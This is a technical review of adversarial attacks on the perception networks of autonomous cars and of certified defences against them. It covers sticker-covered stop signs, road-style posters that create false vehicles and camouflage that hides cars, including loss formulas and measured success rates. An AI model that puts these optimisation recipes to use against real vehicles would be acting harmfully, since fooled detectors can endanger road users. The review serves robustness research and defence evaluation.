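Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that relying on faint patterns can force a choice between accuracy and robustness. They invented a task with two classes, +1 and −1, in which one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of *d* weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label.

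Suppose *d* is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature barely helps predict the class, but for the class +1 the average of all *d* weak features has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves the mean to −0.03, which makes the sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 hardly affects it.

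The theorem limits the robust accuracy of any classifier for this task. If the strong feature is right with probability *p* and the classifier's clean accuracy is 1 − δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With *p* = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. This limit can be worked out from 100 typical cases, of which the classifier gets 99 right. The strong feature is wrong in five of the 100, so the classifier must follow the weak features in at least four of those five. The attacker reverses the weak features in the 95 cases where the strong feature is right. These then look exactly like natural cases of the other class in which the strong feature is wrong, so the classifier again follows the weak features at least 80% of the time and gets at most 19 of the 95 right. In the other five cases, the same attack makes all the features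 point to the wrong class.

A classifier that used only the strong feature would be right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. The conflict is a property of the task, so more training data would not remove it.

The theorem by Tsipras and colleagues doesn't show that a car's network must lose accuracy to become robust, because they chose a task with no highly accurate and robust solution. Accuracy and robustness wouldn't conflict if the strong feature were always right, and human vision suggests that photographs may contain such features. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, and that a network may rely on weak features even when better ones exist. But Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task in which adversarial training finds a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, while ordinary training finds an accurate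 but fragile one.

Measurements mostly agree with the theory, as in Bunzel's comparison of adversarially trained models. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller changes could fool the more accurate ones. However, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise accuracy on unaltered images when there were few training images, particularly on MNIST.

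### Arguments from high dimension

An image with *n* colour values is a point in an *n*-dimensional cube. When *n* is large, almost all of the volume of any region that fills up to half the cube lies close to the region's boundary. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, used this to prove a limit that applies to every classifier, however it was trained. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. With probability at least

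1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

a random image of that class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε, the root of the summed squared changes on a scale from 0 to 1. *U* measures how concentrated the class is, and equals 1 if its images are spread evenly over the cube.

With *U* = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.3%. In a colour image of 1024 by 512 pixels, a change of length 1 could alter every colour value by a fifth of a step on the 0 to 255 scale.

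Real images are very unevenly spread, since random colour values almost never look like a street. *U* can therefore be so large that the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured image classes at several resolutions and found that the share of the cube the classes occupy shrinks exponentially as resolution rises. Pal and colleagues had proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in this way, but such concentration alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists.

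Shafahi and colleagues also showed that having more pixels does not in itself make the problem harder. If every pixel of a digit becomes a block of identical pixels, the best possible classifier is exactly as robust as before, relative to the size of the image. Ordinary networks, however, became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which the researchers attribute to weak training. A CIFAR-10 classifier was far more vulnerable than a digit classifier when both used images with about 3,100 values, even after adversarial training, so the complexity of the images seems to matter more than their size. The theorem usually gives no useful bound when the attack is limited by how much it can change each colour value, as in most of the segmentation experiments.

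In tests by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, however, attacks became easier as resolution rose, even though the classes were more concentrated. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry, the data or the design of the networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) gives some support to design as a cause, because it concerns networks with random weights, which have learned no patterns from data.

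Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that forcing a specific wrong label took only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and that the gap narrowed at higher resolutions. Making a car see a specific false object may therefore be only a little harder than causing any error, although this result comes from classifiers with a single output.

### Randomised smoothing

A guarantee of robustness doesn't require knowing why a network is fragile. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved such a guarantee for a procedure that works with any classifier.

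The software makes many copies of an image and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. The network classifies each copy, and the most frequent label becomes the answer. From the counts, the software calculates a cautious low estimate *pA* of how often the winning label occurs and a cautious high estimate *pB* for the runner-up. No change with a Euclidean length below *R* can then alter the answer:

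R = σ/2 · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1.28 for 90% and −1.28 for 10%. With σ = 0.25, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

The proof is based on the network that is easiest to fool. An attack shifts the cloud of noisy copies in one direction. For two classes, the worst network changes its label at a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. If 90% of the cloud is on the correct side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.32, from the centre. A shift of 0.32 therefore puts the centre on the boundary and makes the vote a tie. No other network with 90% of the cloud on the correct side would lose more votes, so the guarantee holds whatever the network's design or the attacker's method.

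This radius of 0.32 is very small for a street image. A colour image of 1024 by 512 pixels has 1,572,864 values, and changing every value by 10/255 produces a change of length about 49, over 150 times the radius. Within the radius, an attacker could change about 6,700 values, or 0.4% of them, by one step of 1/255 each.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3. More noise gives a larger radius if the network still recognises the object, but it also hides detail. Accuracy on unattacked images fell from 67% at the noise level used for the smaller radius to 44% at the level used for the larger one. Cohen and colleagues note that high-resolution images remain recognisable under more noise, so the radius can grow with resolution.

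### Half a million guarantees at once

Segmentation is harder to certify because every pixel needs its own guarantee. A pixel on the edge between a pedestrian and the road may change label in half of the noisy copies, so requiring every pixel to be stable would leave the whole image without a certificate. An image could also contain over 500 false certificates if each of its 524,288 pixel certificates has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

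*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) addresses both problems with a method called SegCertify. It labels a pixel only if there is strong evidence that the label's share exceeds a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains. All certified pixels have the same radius, R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.17 for σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75.

To keep the chance of any false certificate in the image at 0.1%, the simplest correction divides that 0.1% by the number of pixels. With τ = 0.75, certifying a single pixel takes at least 25 noisy copies of the image, all with the same label for that pixel. If half a million pixels are to be certified, the minimum rises to 70 copies, or to 392 with τ = 0.95. SegCertify uses the somewhat less strict Holm correction, which sorts the pixels by the strength of their evidence and relaxes the requirement a little after each one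 that passes.

The table gives results for 100 Cityscapes images of 1024 by 2048 pixels. In some tests, the software shrank the image before segmentation and enlarged the output afterwards.

| Size the network receives | Certified radius | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Pixels without a label | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, ordinary network | None | 97% | 81% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Full | 0.17 | 88% | 59% | 11% | 93 |
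| Full | 0.34 | 34% | 6% | 40% | 92 |
| Half | 0.34 | 86% | 54% | 10% | 76 |
| Quarter | 0.82 | 77% | 38% | 20% | 230 |

Shrinking the image removes some of the noise, which allows a larger radius, but at quarter size a pedestrian 20 pixels wide becomes only 5 pixels wide. Abstentions also occur mostly where classes meet. In a pedestrian of 20 by 60 pixels, 37% of the area lies within three pixels of the edge, so accuracy may be much lower for distant people than the 88% measured over all pixels.

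Strictly, the proof by Fischer, Baader and Vechev guarantees only that a certified pixel's label keeps more than half of the votes under any attack within the radius, although they state that the pixel keeps its output. An attack could lower the label's share from 76% to 55%, below the threshold, and the software would then abstain. The attacker can't make the software label a certified pedestrian as road, but might make it label parts of the pedestrian "unknown". A car that ignores unknown areas could then miss the pedestrian, and one that brakes for them could brake unnecessarily.

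Many abstentions occur because the network's output alternates between similar classes. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) certifies such pixels under a broader label. If the network labels a pixel "person" in some noisy copies and "rider" in others, the pixel can become "human", and an uncertain bus can become "vehicle" or even "dynamic obstacle". The software uses one set of noisy copies to choose how broad the label should be and a fresh set to test it, because reusing the first would invalidate the statistics. The broader labels reduced abstentions, and a car could brake for a human without first determining whether the person was on a bicycle.

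### Certificates without repeated noise

A method that takes 93 seconds per frame is too slow for a car. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) presents a network whose output can change by at most *L* times the length of the change to the image, a property called Lipschitz continuity. If a pixel's highest-scoring class leads the next by a margin *M*, no image change shorter than *M*/(√2·*L*) can alter the pixel's label. A single run of the network gives the margins for all pixels.

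The attacker also has to divide one limited change in the output among all the pixels. The certificate therefore sorts the pixels from easiest to hardest to change and counts how many the attacker could change before the sum of their squared radii exceeds the square of the limit on the total change. If every pixel of a 1,200-pixel pedestrian has a radius of 0.05, an attack of length 0.17 can change at most 11 of them. Changing all 1,200 would require a length of at least 1.73.

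On Cityscapes images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, this network had a certified pixel accuracy of 81.8% at a radius of 0.1 and 77.3% at 0.17, and took about 0.1 seconds per image. In the same comparison, SegCertify reached 83.1% and 84.8% but took about a minute per image. SegCertify had already reached 88% at a radius of 0.17 in 2021, with a different network, so recent progress has been mainly in speed. Smoothing can be more accurate with more noisy copies, or with a diffusion model that removes the noise before segmentation, as in *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023), but this takes more computation.

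Certified accuracy counts missed and invented objects together. Massena and colleagues also certify the false negative rate, the share of an object's pixels that the network misses. In their test on medical images of polyps, no attack of length 0.1 could make the network miss more than 61% of the polyp pixels on average, and at length 0.3 the limit was 87%. Such a weak guarantee would be of little use for detecting pedestrians.

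### Masks against printed patches

A patch can change its pixels by any amount, so a guarantee that holds only within a small Euclidean radius gives no protection against it. Masking defences instead rely on the patch covering only a small area. PatchCleanser, a defence for classifiers, uses a set of masks such that any patch up to a chosen size fits completely under at least one of them.

The classifier first labels the image once under each mask. If all the labels agree, the software returns that label. If they disagree, the software takes each masked image with a minority label and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. It accepts the minority label only if the classifier gives that same label to every double-masked version of that image. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

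The software can certify a clean image if the classifier labels it correctly under every possible pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, one mask covers it completely, and the image under that mask keeps its correct label whatever second mask the software adds. A wrong label therefore can't be unanimous in the first round, because the covering mask produces the correct one. A wrong minority label can't pass the second round either, because one of the masks added in that round covers the patch and restores the correct label.

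Traffic signs are difficult for PatchCleanser because a mask can hide the only part that distinguishes two signs. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena and Verma (2026) found that PatchCleanser with an ordinary classifier certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of images in GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. They retrained the classifier on signs partly hidden by pairs of the same masks, with extra masks over the centre. Accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier against patches computed for each image then rose from 74.6% to 85.7%. These figures are accuracies under particular attacks, not certified rates.

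Checking every pair of masks is also slow. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) needs only one round of masking, so the work grows with the number of masks instead of its square. Its reported certified accuracy is up to 13.4% higher than PatchCleanser's on ImageNet, ImageNette and CIFAR-10, none of which is a road dataset. PatchCleanser's certificate also starts from a clean image with a known label, whereas a car may receive an image that already contains a patch. *MRCert* (2026) describes what it calls the first masking defence that can certify the recovered label in that situation.

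Demasked smoothing, which Yatsura and colleagues introduced in 2022, extends masking to segmentation. It hides different parts of the image, fills the gaps with an inpainting model and segments every version. If there are five versions, a patch can affect at most two, and all five agree on a pixel's label without an attack, then at least three votes stay the same under attack and so does the majority label. ObjectSeeker, from Xiang and colleagues in the same year, runs an object detector on many masked versions of the image and combines the boxes. It certifies an object if at least one version without the patch will still produce a box for it, wherever the attacker puts the patch. The patch may still add extra boxes, so the guarantee does not cover false objects.

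### Attacks outside the guarantees

The table shows which errors each guarantee rules out when its conditions hold.

| Method | Missed objects | Invented objects | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed segmentation | Yes, for correct certified pixels, except by abstention | Yes, for correct certified pixels | Change shorter than the radius |
| Certified false negative rate | Limits the share of missed pixels | No | Change shorter than the radius |
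| PatchCleanser, CertMask | Yes, as a wrong label for a certified image | Yes, as a wrong label for a certified image | Patch fits under a mask |
| Demasked smoothing | Yes, for correct certified pixels | Yes, for correct certified pixels | Patch within the assumed size |
| ObjectSeeker | Yes, for certified objects | No | Patch within the assumed size |

Most physical attacks far exceed the Euclidean limits. A sticker that alters 1,200 pixels by 200 steps in all three colours produces a change of length 47. Brightening the whole 1024 by 512 image by one step produces a change of length 4.9, about fifteen times the radius in the worked example, so a slight change in daylight falls outside the guarantee. Projected light and coloured films over the lens can change the image far more than that.

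Patch certificates cover large changes, but only in a small area. They would not cover a car painted all over or a projection that lights up the whole road. A patch that covers most of a pedestrian is also a problem, because any mask large enough to hide the patch also hides most of the pedestrian.

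## Experiments with printed signs, patches and painted vehicles

A car's camera records a sticker on a stop sign from a new position in every frame, in whatever light there is, so the attacker doesn't control the pixels that the car's software receives. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that printed patches suit driving scenes better than noise computed for one image, because the noise stops working when the angle or light changes.

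### What the camera records of a printed pattern

A camera captures less detail on a sign that is farther away. Suppose a camera has a field of view of 50 degrees and takes images 2,048 pixels wide. A stop sign 76 cm high is then about 334 pixels high in the image at 5 metres, but only 67 at 25 metres. A sticker 10 cm wide shrinks from 44 pixels to 9, so a fine pattern on it blurs into a few average colours. From 60 degrees to the side, the sign also looks half as wide.

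Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, describe several other difficulties. Weather and dirt change how the sign looks, and the camera may not register very faint changes at all. The attacker can't alter the background, which most digital attacks do. Printers also can't reproduce every colour. To allow for this, Eykholt and colleagues added a penalty called the non-printability score, taken from an earlier attack on face recognition:

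NPS = sum over colours used [ product over printable colours of |colour used − printable colour| ]

A colour in the pattern adds no penalty if the printer can produce it, because one factor in the product is then zero. Any other colour adds a positive penalty, which pushes the pattern towards printable colours.

### Expectation over transformation

Most physical attacks deal with changing views through a method called expectation over transformation, or EOT, which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced. The attacker looks for a single pattern that works on average over many simulated views:

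min over δ of E[ J( f( t(x, δ) ), y* ) ]

Here δ is the pattern, *x* the scene, *f* the network and *y\** the wrong output the attacker wants. The randomly chosen transformation *t* places the pattern in the scene and changes its size, angle or brightness. *J* is the loss, and E is the average over scenes and transformations.

At each step, the attacker draws a batch of random views, inserts the pattern into each, computes the gradient for the pattern's colours and averages the gradients. If a change helps at 5 metres and does equal harm at 20 metres, the two gradients cancel. Metzen and colleagues similarly averaged gradients over different street scenes to make their universal patterns. EOT also averages over how the object looks from different places.

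How well an attack works depends on how realistic the simulated views are. Eykholt and colleagues combined computer-made variations with photographs of signs taken from several distances and angles, because they expected the computer-made ones to miss some physical effects. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) supplemented the usual transformations with blur, to imitate a shaking camera, and lower resolution, to imitate a distant sign.

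A good average can also hide views in which the attack fails, a criticism of EOT that Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) make in *R-PGA*. Suppose an attacker wants to hide a car, and the loss is high when the detector still finds it. One pattern has a loss of 0.2 in three views and 3.0 in a fourth, and another has a loss of 1.0 in all four. EOT selects the first because its average loss is lower (0.9 rather than 1.0), although the detector may find the car easily in the fourth view.

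Lou and colleagues instead minimise a quantity that gives bad views more weight:

τ · log( Σ exp(Lᵢ / τ) )

*Lᵢ* is the loss in view *i*, and τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the worst views dominate. In the example, the first pattern now scores 3.17 and the second 2.39, so the second now counts as the better attack. The fourth view has 85% of the weight in the first pattern's gradient, up from 25% under plain averaging.

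### Stickers on stop signs

RP2, an attack by Eykholt and colleagues, became the standard example of a physical attack on a road sign. The attacker first computes a change over the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrates the change in the few places where the classifier is most vulnerable. The attacker then computes the final pattern for stickers in those places, shaped to look like graffiti.

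The researchers tested the attack on two sign classifiers they had built, LISA-CNN for American signs and GTSRB-CNN for mostly German ones. Each stationary test covered 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres). For the driving tests, they put a phone on a car, filmed a stop sign while approaching it from about 250 feet (76 metres) at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame.

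| Change to the sign | Classifier | Intended wrong label | Stationary success | Driving success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Graffiti-style stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 | – |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |
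| Poster with a faded arrow on a right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 | – |

The graffiti-style stickers failed five times, all within 10 feet of the sign. The classifier chose "stop" in four of those cases and "yield" in the other. The black and white stickers succeeded in every test, but some results were close. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%.

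The attacker created a false stop sign only in the case of the right-turn sign. In the 11 successful views, LISA-CNN's confidence in "stop" ranged from 13% to 52% and exceeded 50% only once. Software that ignores uncertain answers would probably have discarded most of these classifications.

In these tests, people cropped every frame to the sign by hand. When Eykholt and colleagues used looser random crops, the attack's success rate at producing the intended label fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN still misclassified the sign 90% of the time, and GTSRB-CNN did so every time. A car has to find the sign before it can classify it, and these experiments didn't test that step.

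### Hiding a sign and inventing one

An object detector is harder to fool than a classifier, because the attack must affect whether the software finds an object at all, and must do so in most frames. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) reports that Lu and colleagues had found that physical patterns made for classifiers did not fool the YOLO and Faster R-CNN detectors. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* concluded that adversarial road signs were not yet dangerous to detectors. The RP2 team adapted its method to YOLO, but Zhao and colleagues give its tested range as 9 metres for hiding a stop sign and 3 metres for creating a false one, both from straight ahead.

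Zhao and colleagues developed both kinds of attack together, and later papers call their method SIB. For hiding, they minimised

α · C + β · p + c / D

*C* is the detector's confidence that a box contains an object, *p* is the probability it gives to "stop sign", and *D* measures how much the stickers change the detector's internal features for the sign. The other letters are weights. Because *D* is in the denominator, the attack favors stickers that increase it and so disrupt the sign's features before they reach the output.

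They also placed the simulated sign in backgrounds where stop signs occur, instead of random ones. This raised the share of frames in which YOLO V3 missed the sign from 31% to 53%, viewed from straight ahead at 5 to 25 metres. Disrupting the detector's internal features as well raised it to 60%.

For an appearing attack to work, the detector must mistake a poster for a stop sign both when the poster is tiny in the image and when it is large. Zhao and colleagues computed one pattern for long distances and another for short ones, then nested the two in a single 60 by 60 cm poster. To hide a real stop sign, they covered 20% to 25% of it with stickers. They filmed the poster and the stickered sign with phones at angles up to 60 degrees, on a cloudy day and a sunny day.

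Hiding a real sign worked best from far away, and the false stop sign worked best up close. Averaged over the angles, hiding succeeded in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but in 70% at 10 to 15 metres. The false stop sign succeeded in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres on the cloudy day, and on the sunny day its success rate fell rapidly beyond 15 metres. A detector recognises a real sign more easily up close, which makes the sign harder to hide, while a false sign depends on the camera recording its features clearly.

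Zhao and colleagues quote a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h on a dry road, so a car at that speed can't stop in time if it first detects a stop sign at 10 metres. A false sign that appears at 10 metres could also be dangerous because it could cause sudden braking.

The attack also hid the sign more often from the side than from the front, succeeding in 83% of frames at 60 degrees and 60% from straight ahead. YOLO V3 detected an ordinary stop sign about as well from the side as from the front, so the angle alone doesn't explain the difference. From straight ahead, the detector still found the altered sign in 40% of frames. At 30 frames a second, that would be about 12 detections per second if they were evenly spread, and tracking software might accept the sign after a few of them.

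The two attacks also transferred differently to other detectors. Stickers computed on YOLO V3 hid the sign from most of the detectors in less than 20% of outdoor frames. Three detectors that the attack had not used detected the false sign in 47% to 56% of outdoor frames. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some detectors are especially sensitive to stop signs, which makes a real one hard to hide and a false one easy to create. But stickers computed on Faster R-CNN transferred better, hiding the sign from other detectors in 58% to 78% of outdoor frames.

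Each transfer test behind these percentages used a clip of about 660 to 920 frames, or 20 to 30 seconds of film. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a 900-frame clip provides much less evidence than 900 separate approaches would.

*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, whose attack later papers call FTE, describes a larger set of experiments with the YOLO v5 detector. The researchers tested hiding attacks, appearing attacks and attacks that made the detector misread a real sign. They recorded more than 1,000 outdoor clips containing over 100,000 frames, in sunshine, under cloud and at night, at different distances and angles. They report that the attacks were effective across these conditions, and that the hiding attack and one misreading attack also fooled a 2021 production car.

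An attacker may not need to alter a real traffic sign. In *Rogue Signs* (2018), researchers altered advertisements and logos so that software classified them as traffic signs. They reported a success rate above 95%, including in drive-by tests. An appearing attack is easier to carry out than a hiding attack because the attacker can choose where to put the false sign.

### Printed patches against segmentation

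A patch may do little harm if the network mislabels only the patch itself. If a patch on a wall is labeled as fence, for example, the car has no reason to brake. To hide a pedestrian or make the road appear blocked in the segmentation map, the patch has to cause errors beyond its own area. Nakka and Salzmann's digital patch did this to a network that uses context from a wide area of the image, but the patch covered 2.3% of the image.

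On a real street, a patch rarely fills that much of the image. If a camera has a 50-degree field of view and its image is twice as wide as high, a poster one metre square covers 2.3% of the image at 10 metres and less than 0.6% at 20 metres. The poster also moves towards the edge of the image as the car approaches, whereas Nakka and Salzmann's patch stayed in the centre.

In 2022, Nesti and colleagues tested printed patches for driving scenes. They computed patches for particular scenes in the CARLA driving simulator and used EOT to make them robust. According to *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), the EOT patches worked better than ordinary ones in both the simulator and real experiments. The patches lowered the segmentation networks' accuracy, but segmentation was harder to corrupt than classification and detection had been with earlier patches. *Physical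 Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) reports that the attack was significantly weaker in real scenes.

Printed patches can still work against segmentation. In *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022), researchers computed a patch entirely in simulation, printed it and attached it to a real cylinder. The network then labelled the cylinder's pixels as a cube. For these tests, they photographed 10 arrangements of simple objects from 10 viewpoints each. This was much easier for the attacker than hiding a pedestrian from several metres away, because the patch was on the object whose label it changed and the network only had to distinguish simple shapes.

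### Posters that create false vehicles

Many newer driving systems combine the images from several cameras into a single overhead map of the surroundings, called a bird's-eye view. A detector uses this map to place three-dimensional boxes around objects. To make such a system detect a vehicle that isn't there, an attack has to produce a box at a believable position on the road.

*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes posters that lie flat on the road and look like its surface, but make a detector report a vehicle that isn't there. The method, AdvRoad, trains a generator on two competing aims. One part of the loss rewards posters that make the detector report a vehicle. The other rewards posters that fool a second network, which learns to distinguish them from more than 2,000 drone photos of real road surfaces. For each simulated view, the software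 uses the camera's geometry to calculate where a 2-by-4-metre poster would appear in the image.

Wang and colleagues made 2,000 attempts per detector on stored images, with posters 7 to 10 metres from the car. The table gives the share of attempts in which the detector placed a box within 2 metres of the poster's centre.

| Poster | BEVDet | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Random pattern | 8.0% | 1.4% |
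| Photograph of a real vehicle | 30.4% | 6.3% |
| Road-style poster (AdvRoad) | 62.6% | 44.5% |
| Poster with no limit on its appearance (AdvPoster) | 91.0% | 82.6% |

Making the posters look like road therefore greatly reduced the attack's success rate. The photograph also noticeably affected BEVDet, even though nobody had optimised it to fool the detector.

The results for AdvRoad probably overstate what one printed poster would achieve. After training the generator, Wang and colleagues adjusted the poster separately for each scene, with 30 further rounds of optimisation. Without this step, the success rate on BEVDet was 23.4%. Someone can prepare a poster for one stretch of road, but can't change it for each camera frame. The researchers also counted every box with a confidence above 0.1, and a higher threshold would probably remove some of the false vehicles.

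Posters designed to fool one detector often worked poorly on others. Wang and colleagues generated 500 posters for one detector and tested the ten most effective on another. Posters made for one version of BEVDet succeeded in 25.5% of attempts on a related detector with the same underlying image network, and in 10.5% on one with a different network. The lowest success rate for posters transferred from BEVFormer to the BEVDet family was 2.4%, barely above the rate with no poster.

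For the physical test, the researchers built their own camera platform and trained a detector for it, because a three-dimensional detector depends on the camera's geometry. They printed a poster on cheap banner fabric and got these results:

| Condition | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlit area | 170 of 344 | 49.4% |
| Partly covered poster | 92 of 210 | 43.8% |
| Wrinkled poster | 103 of 256 | 40.2% |
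| Shaded area | 78 of 276 | 28.3% |
| Indoors | 57 of 292 | 19.5% |

Light affected Wang and colleagues' poster attack more than damage to the poster did. They found that wrinkles and obstructions mostly shifted the false vehicle's position, while changes in overall colour could make the attack fail. A road-style poster contains only subtle colour differences, so it needs more accurate printing than a brightly coloured one. Wang and colleagues expected poor results at night and in rain, but did not test either.

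AdvRoad's subtle posters were harder to defend against. After Wang and colleagues briefly retrained the detectors on images containing the posters, AdvPoster's success rate fell below 2%, while AdvRoad's was still about 20%. AdvPoster is a single fixed pattern that a detector can learn to ignore, whereas AdvRoad's generator can produce many patterns.

### Camouflage that hides a vehicle

A patch on the back of a car is not visible to another car approaching from the side, so attackers can cover the whole body with a pattern instead. Software computes the pattern by wrapping it around a three-dimensional model of the car, rendering the car from many directions and using the gradients to adjust the pattern.

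Lou and colleagues tested R-PGA from many viewpoints, but only against detectors that process single images, not systems that combine several cameras. They reconstruct the car from photographs as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting, instead of using a simplified model. Ordinary splatting stores colour and lighting together, which would let the attack give the car a different pattern for each viewpoint. R-PGA separates the surface's own colour from the light falling on it, so it produces one pattern that an attacker can print.

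The simulated test used 4,320 images in six kinds of light and weather. The score was average precision, which combines missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect detector. R-PGA lowered YOLO V3's score from 0.53 to 0.02. It had a weaker effect on DINO and GLIP, two larger and newer models that were not used to create the attack. It lowered DINO's score from 0.90 to 0.74 and GLIP's from 0.94 to 0.67.

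The physical test used a 1:24 scale model car, with about 1,200 photographs for each camouflage. The table compares YOLO V3's average precision in both tests. All the methods listed except R-PGA are earlier camouflage methods that Lou and colleagues tested in the same way.

| Camouflage | Simulated car | Model car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| DTA | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| ACTIVE | 0.35 | 0.33 |
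| GCAC | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| GRAC | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| R-PGA | 0.02 | 0.28 |

Methods that did better in simulation did not reliably do better on the model car. ACTIVE was the weakest of the six in simulation but second best on the model car, while GRAC was second best in simulation but second worst on the model car. The two tests used different viewpoints and lighting, which may explain some of this. R-PGA's lead on the model car is smaller than Lou and colleagues state. They compare it with RAUCA-E2E, which was 0.06 behind, but ACTIVE was only about 0.04 behind.

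The photographs were also taken from higher up than a following car's camera would be. The cameras were 20 to 50 cm from the model and pointed down at 30 or 60 degrees. At full scale, they would be about 5 to 12 metres from the car and roughly 2 to 10 metres above it.

Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, attacked systems that combine images from six cameras into a bird's-eye-view map. Their method, BEVCA, renders the same simulated scene with the camouflaged car and without any car, then passes both versions through the part of the network that builds the map. It adjusts the camouflage to minimize the difference between the two maps, so that the car's place on the map looks like empty road.

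The comparison has to focus on the area around the car, because the car affects only about 3% of the map and small differences elsewhere obscure the useful gradient. Lyu and colleagues lowered BEVFormer's average precision for cars from 0.618 to 0.612 by comparing the whole map, and to 0.191 by comparing only the area around the car. An attack on the detector's confidence scores lowered it to 0.564.

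A pattern computed this way can affect several kinds of software, because detection and segmentation may both use the same sort of map. In simulation, the camouflage roughly halved the vehicle IoU of three bird's-eye-view segmentation networks not used to compute it, in one case from 0.609 to 0.307. It worked from most directions, but not all. In one of the 24 combinations of direction and distance that Lyu and colleagues tested, at 15 metres, the IoU was 0.641, slightly above the overall score for a normally painted car.

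The researchers then covered a full-size Audi with the printed camouflage and recorded it with six cameras. They collected 150 samples for each of three paint schemes. The success rate is the share of cars that the detector found with normal paint but missed with camouflage.

| Detector | Earlier camouflage (CNCA) | BEVCA |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base (used to compute BEVCA) | 30.0% | 49.6% |
| BEVFormer-small | 29.5% | 47.0% |
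| BEVDet-R50 | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 35.0% | 42.1% |

The attack counted as a success if the detector placed no box that overlapped the true one with an IoU of at least 0.5, so a success could mean an inaccurate box rather than a missed car. Lyu and colleagues show simulated examples of this, and a driving system might still brake for a misplaced box. The third paint scheme was normal paint rather than a random pattern, so the test doesn't show how much of the effect came from an unusual appearance alone.

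In simulation, Lyu and colleagues retrained the networks on 500 images of camouflaged cars. This raised BEVFormer-base's score under attack from 0.191 to 0.615, almost its normal level, but BEVFormer-small recovered only to 0.479. The researchers don't report testing the retrained networks against a new camouflage computed to fool them, a test that many earlier defences failed. Compressing the camera images did not help, and strong JPEG compression lowered the score under attack further, to 0.113.

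### Weak baselines and attacks that are hard to repeat

Many later studies of sign attacks and defences use RP2 for comparison, but the classifiers in the RP2 experiments were simple even for their time. LISA-CNN had three convolutional layers, distinguished only 17 kinds of sign, and misclassified 9% of the clean signs in its test set. A network like this is probably much easier to fool than a modern detector trained on more varied images, so a successful attack on it is weak evidence about the software in a car.

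Comparisons between attacks can also favour the newest one. Lyu and colleagues applied the published patterns of six earlier methods to their car without adapting them to bird's-eye-view systems. Five of those methods had targeted detectors that use single images. The old patterns transferred poorly, but the comparison did not test how well the old methods would work if they were used to make new patterns for bird's-eye-view systems.

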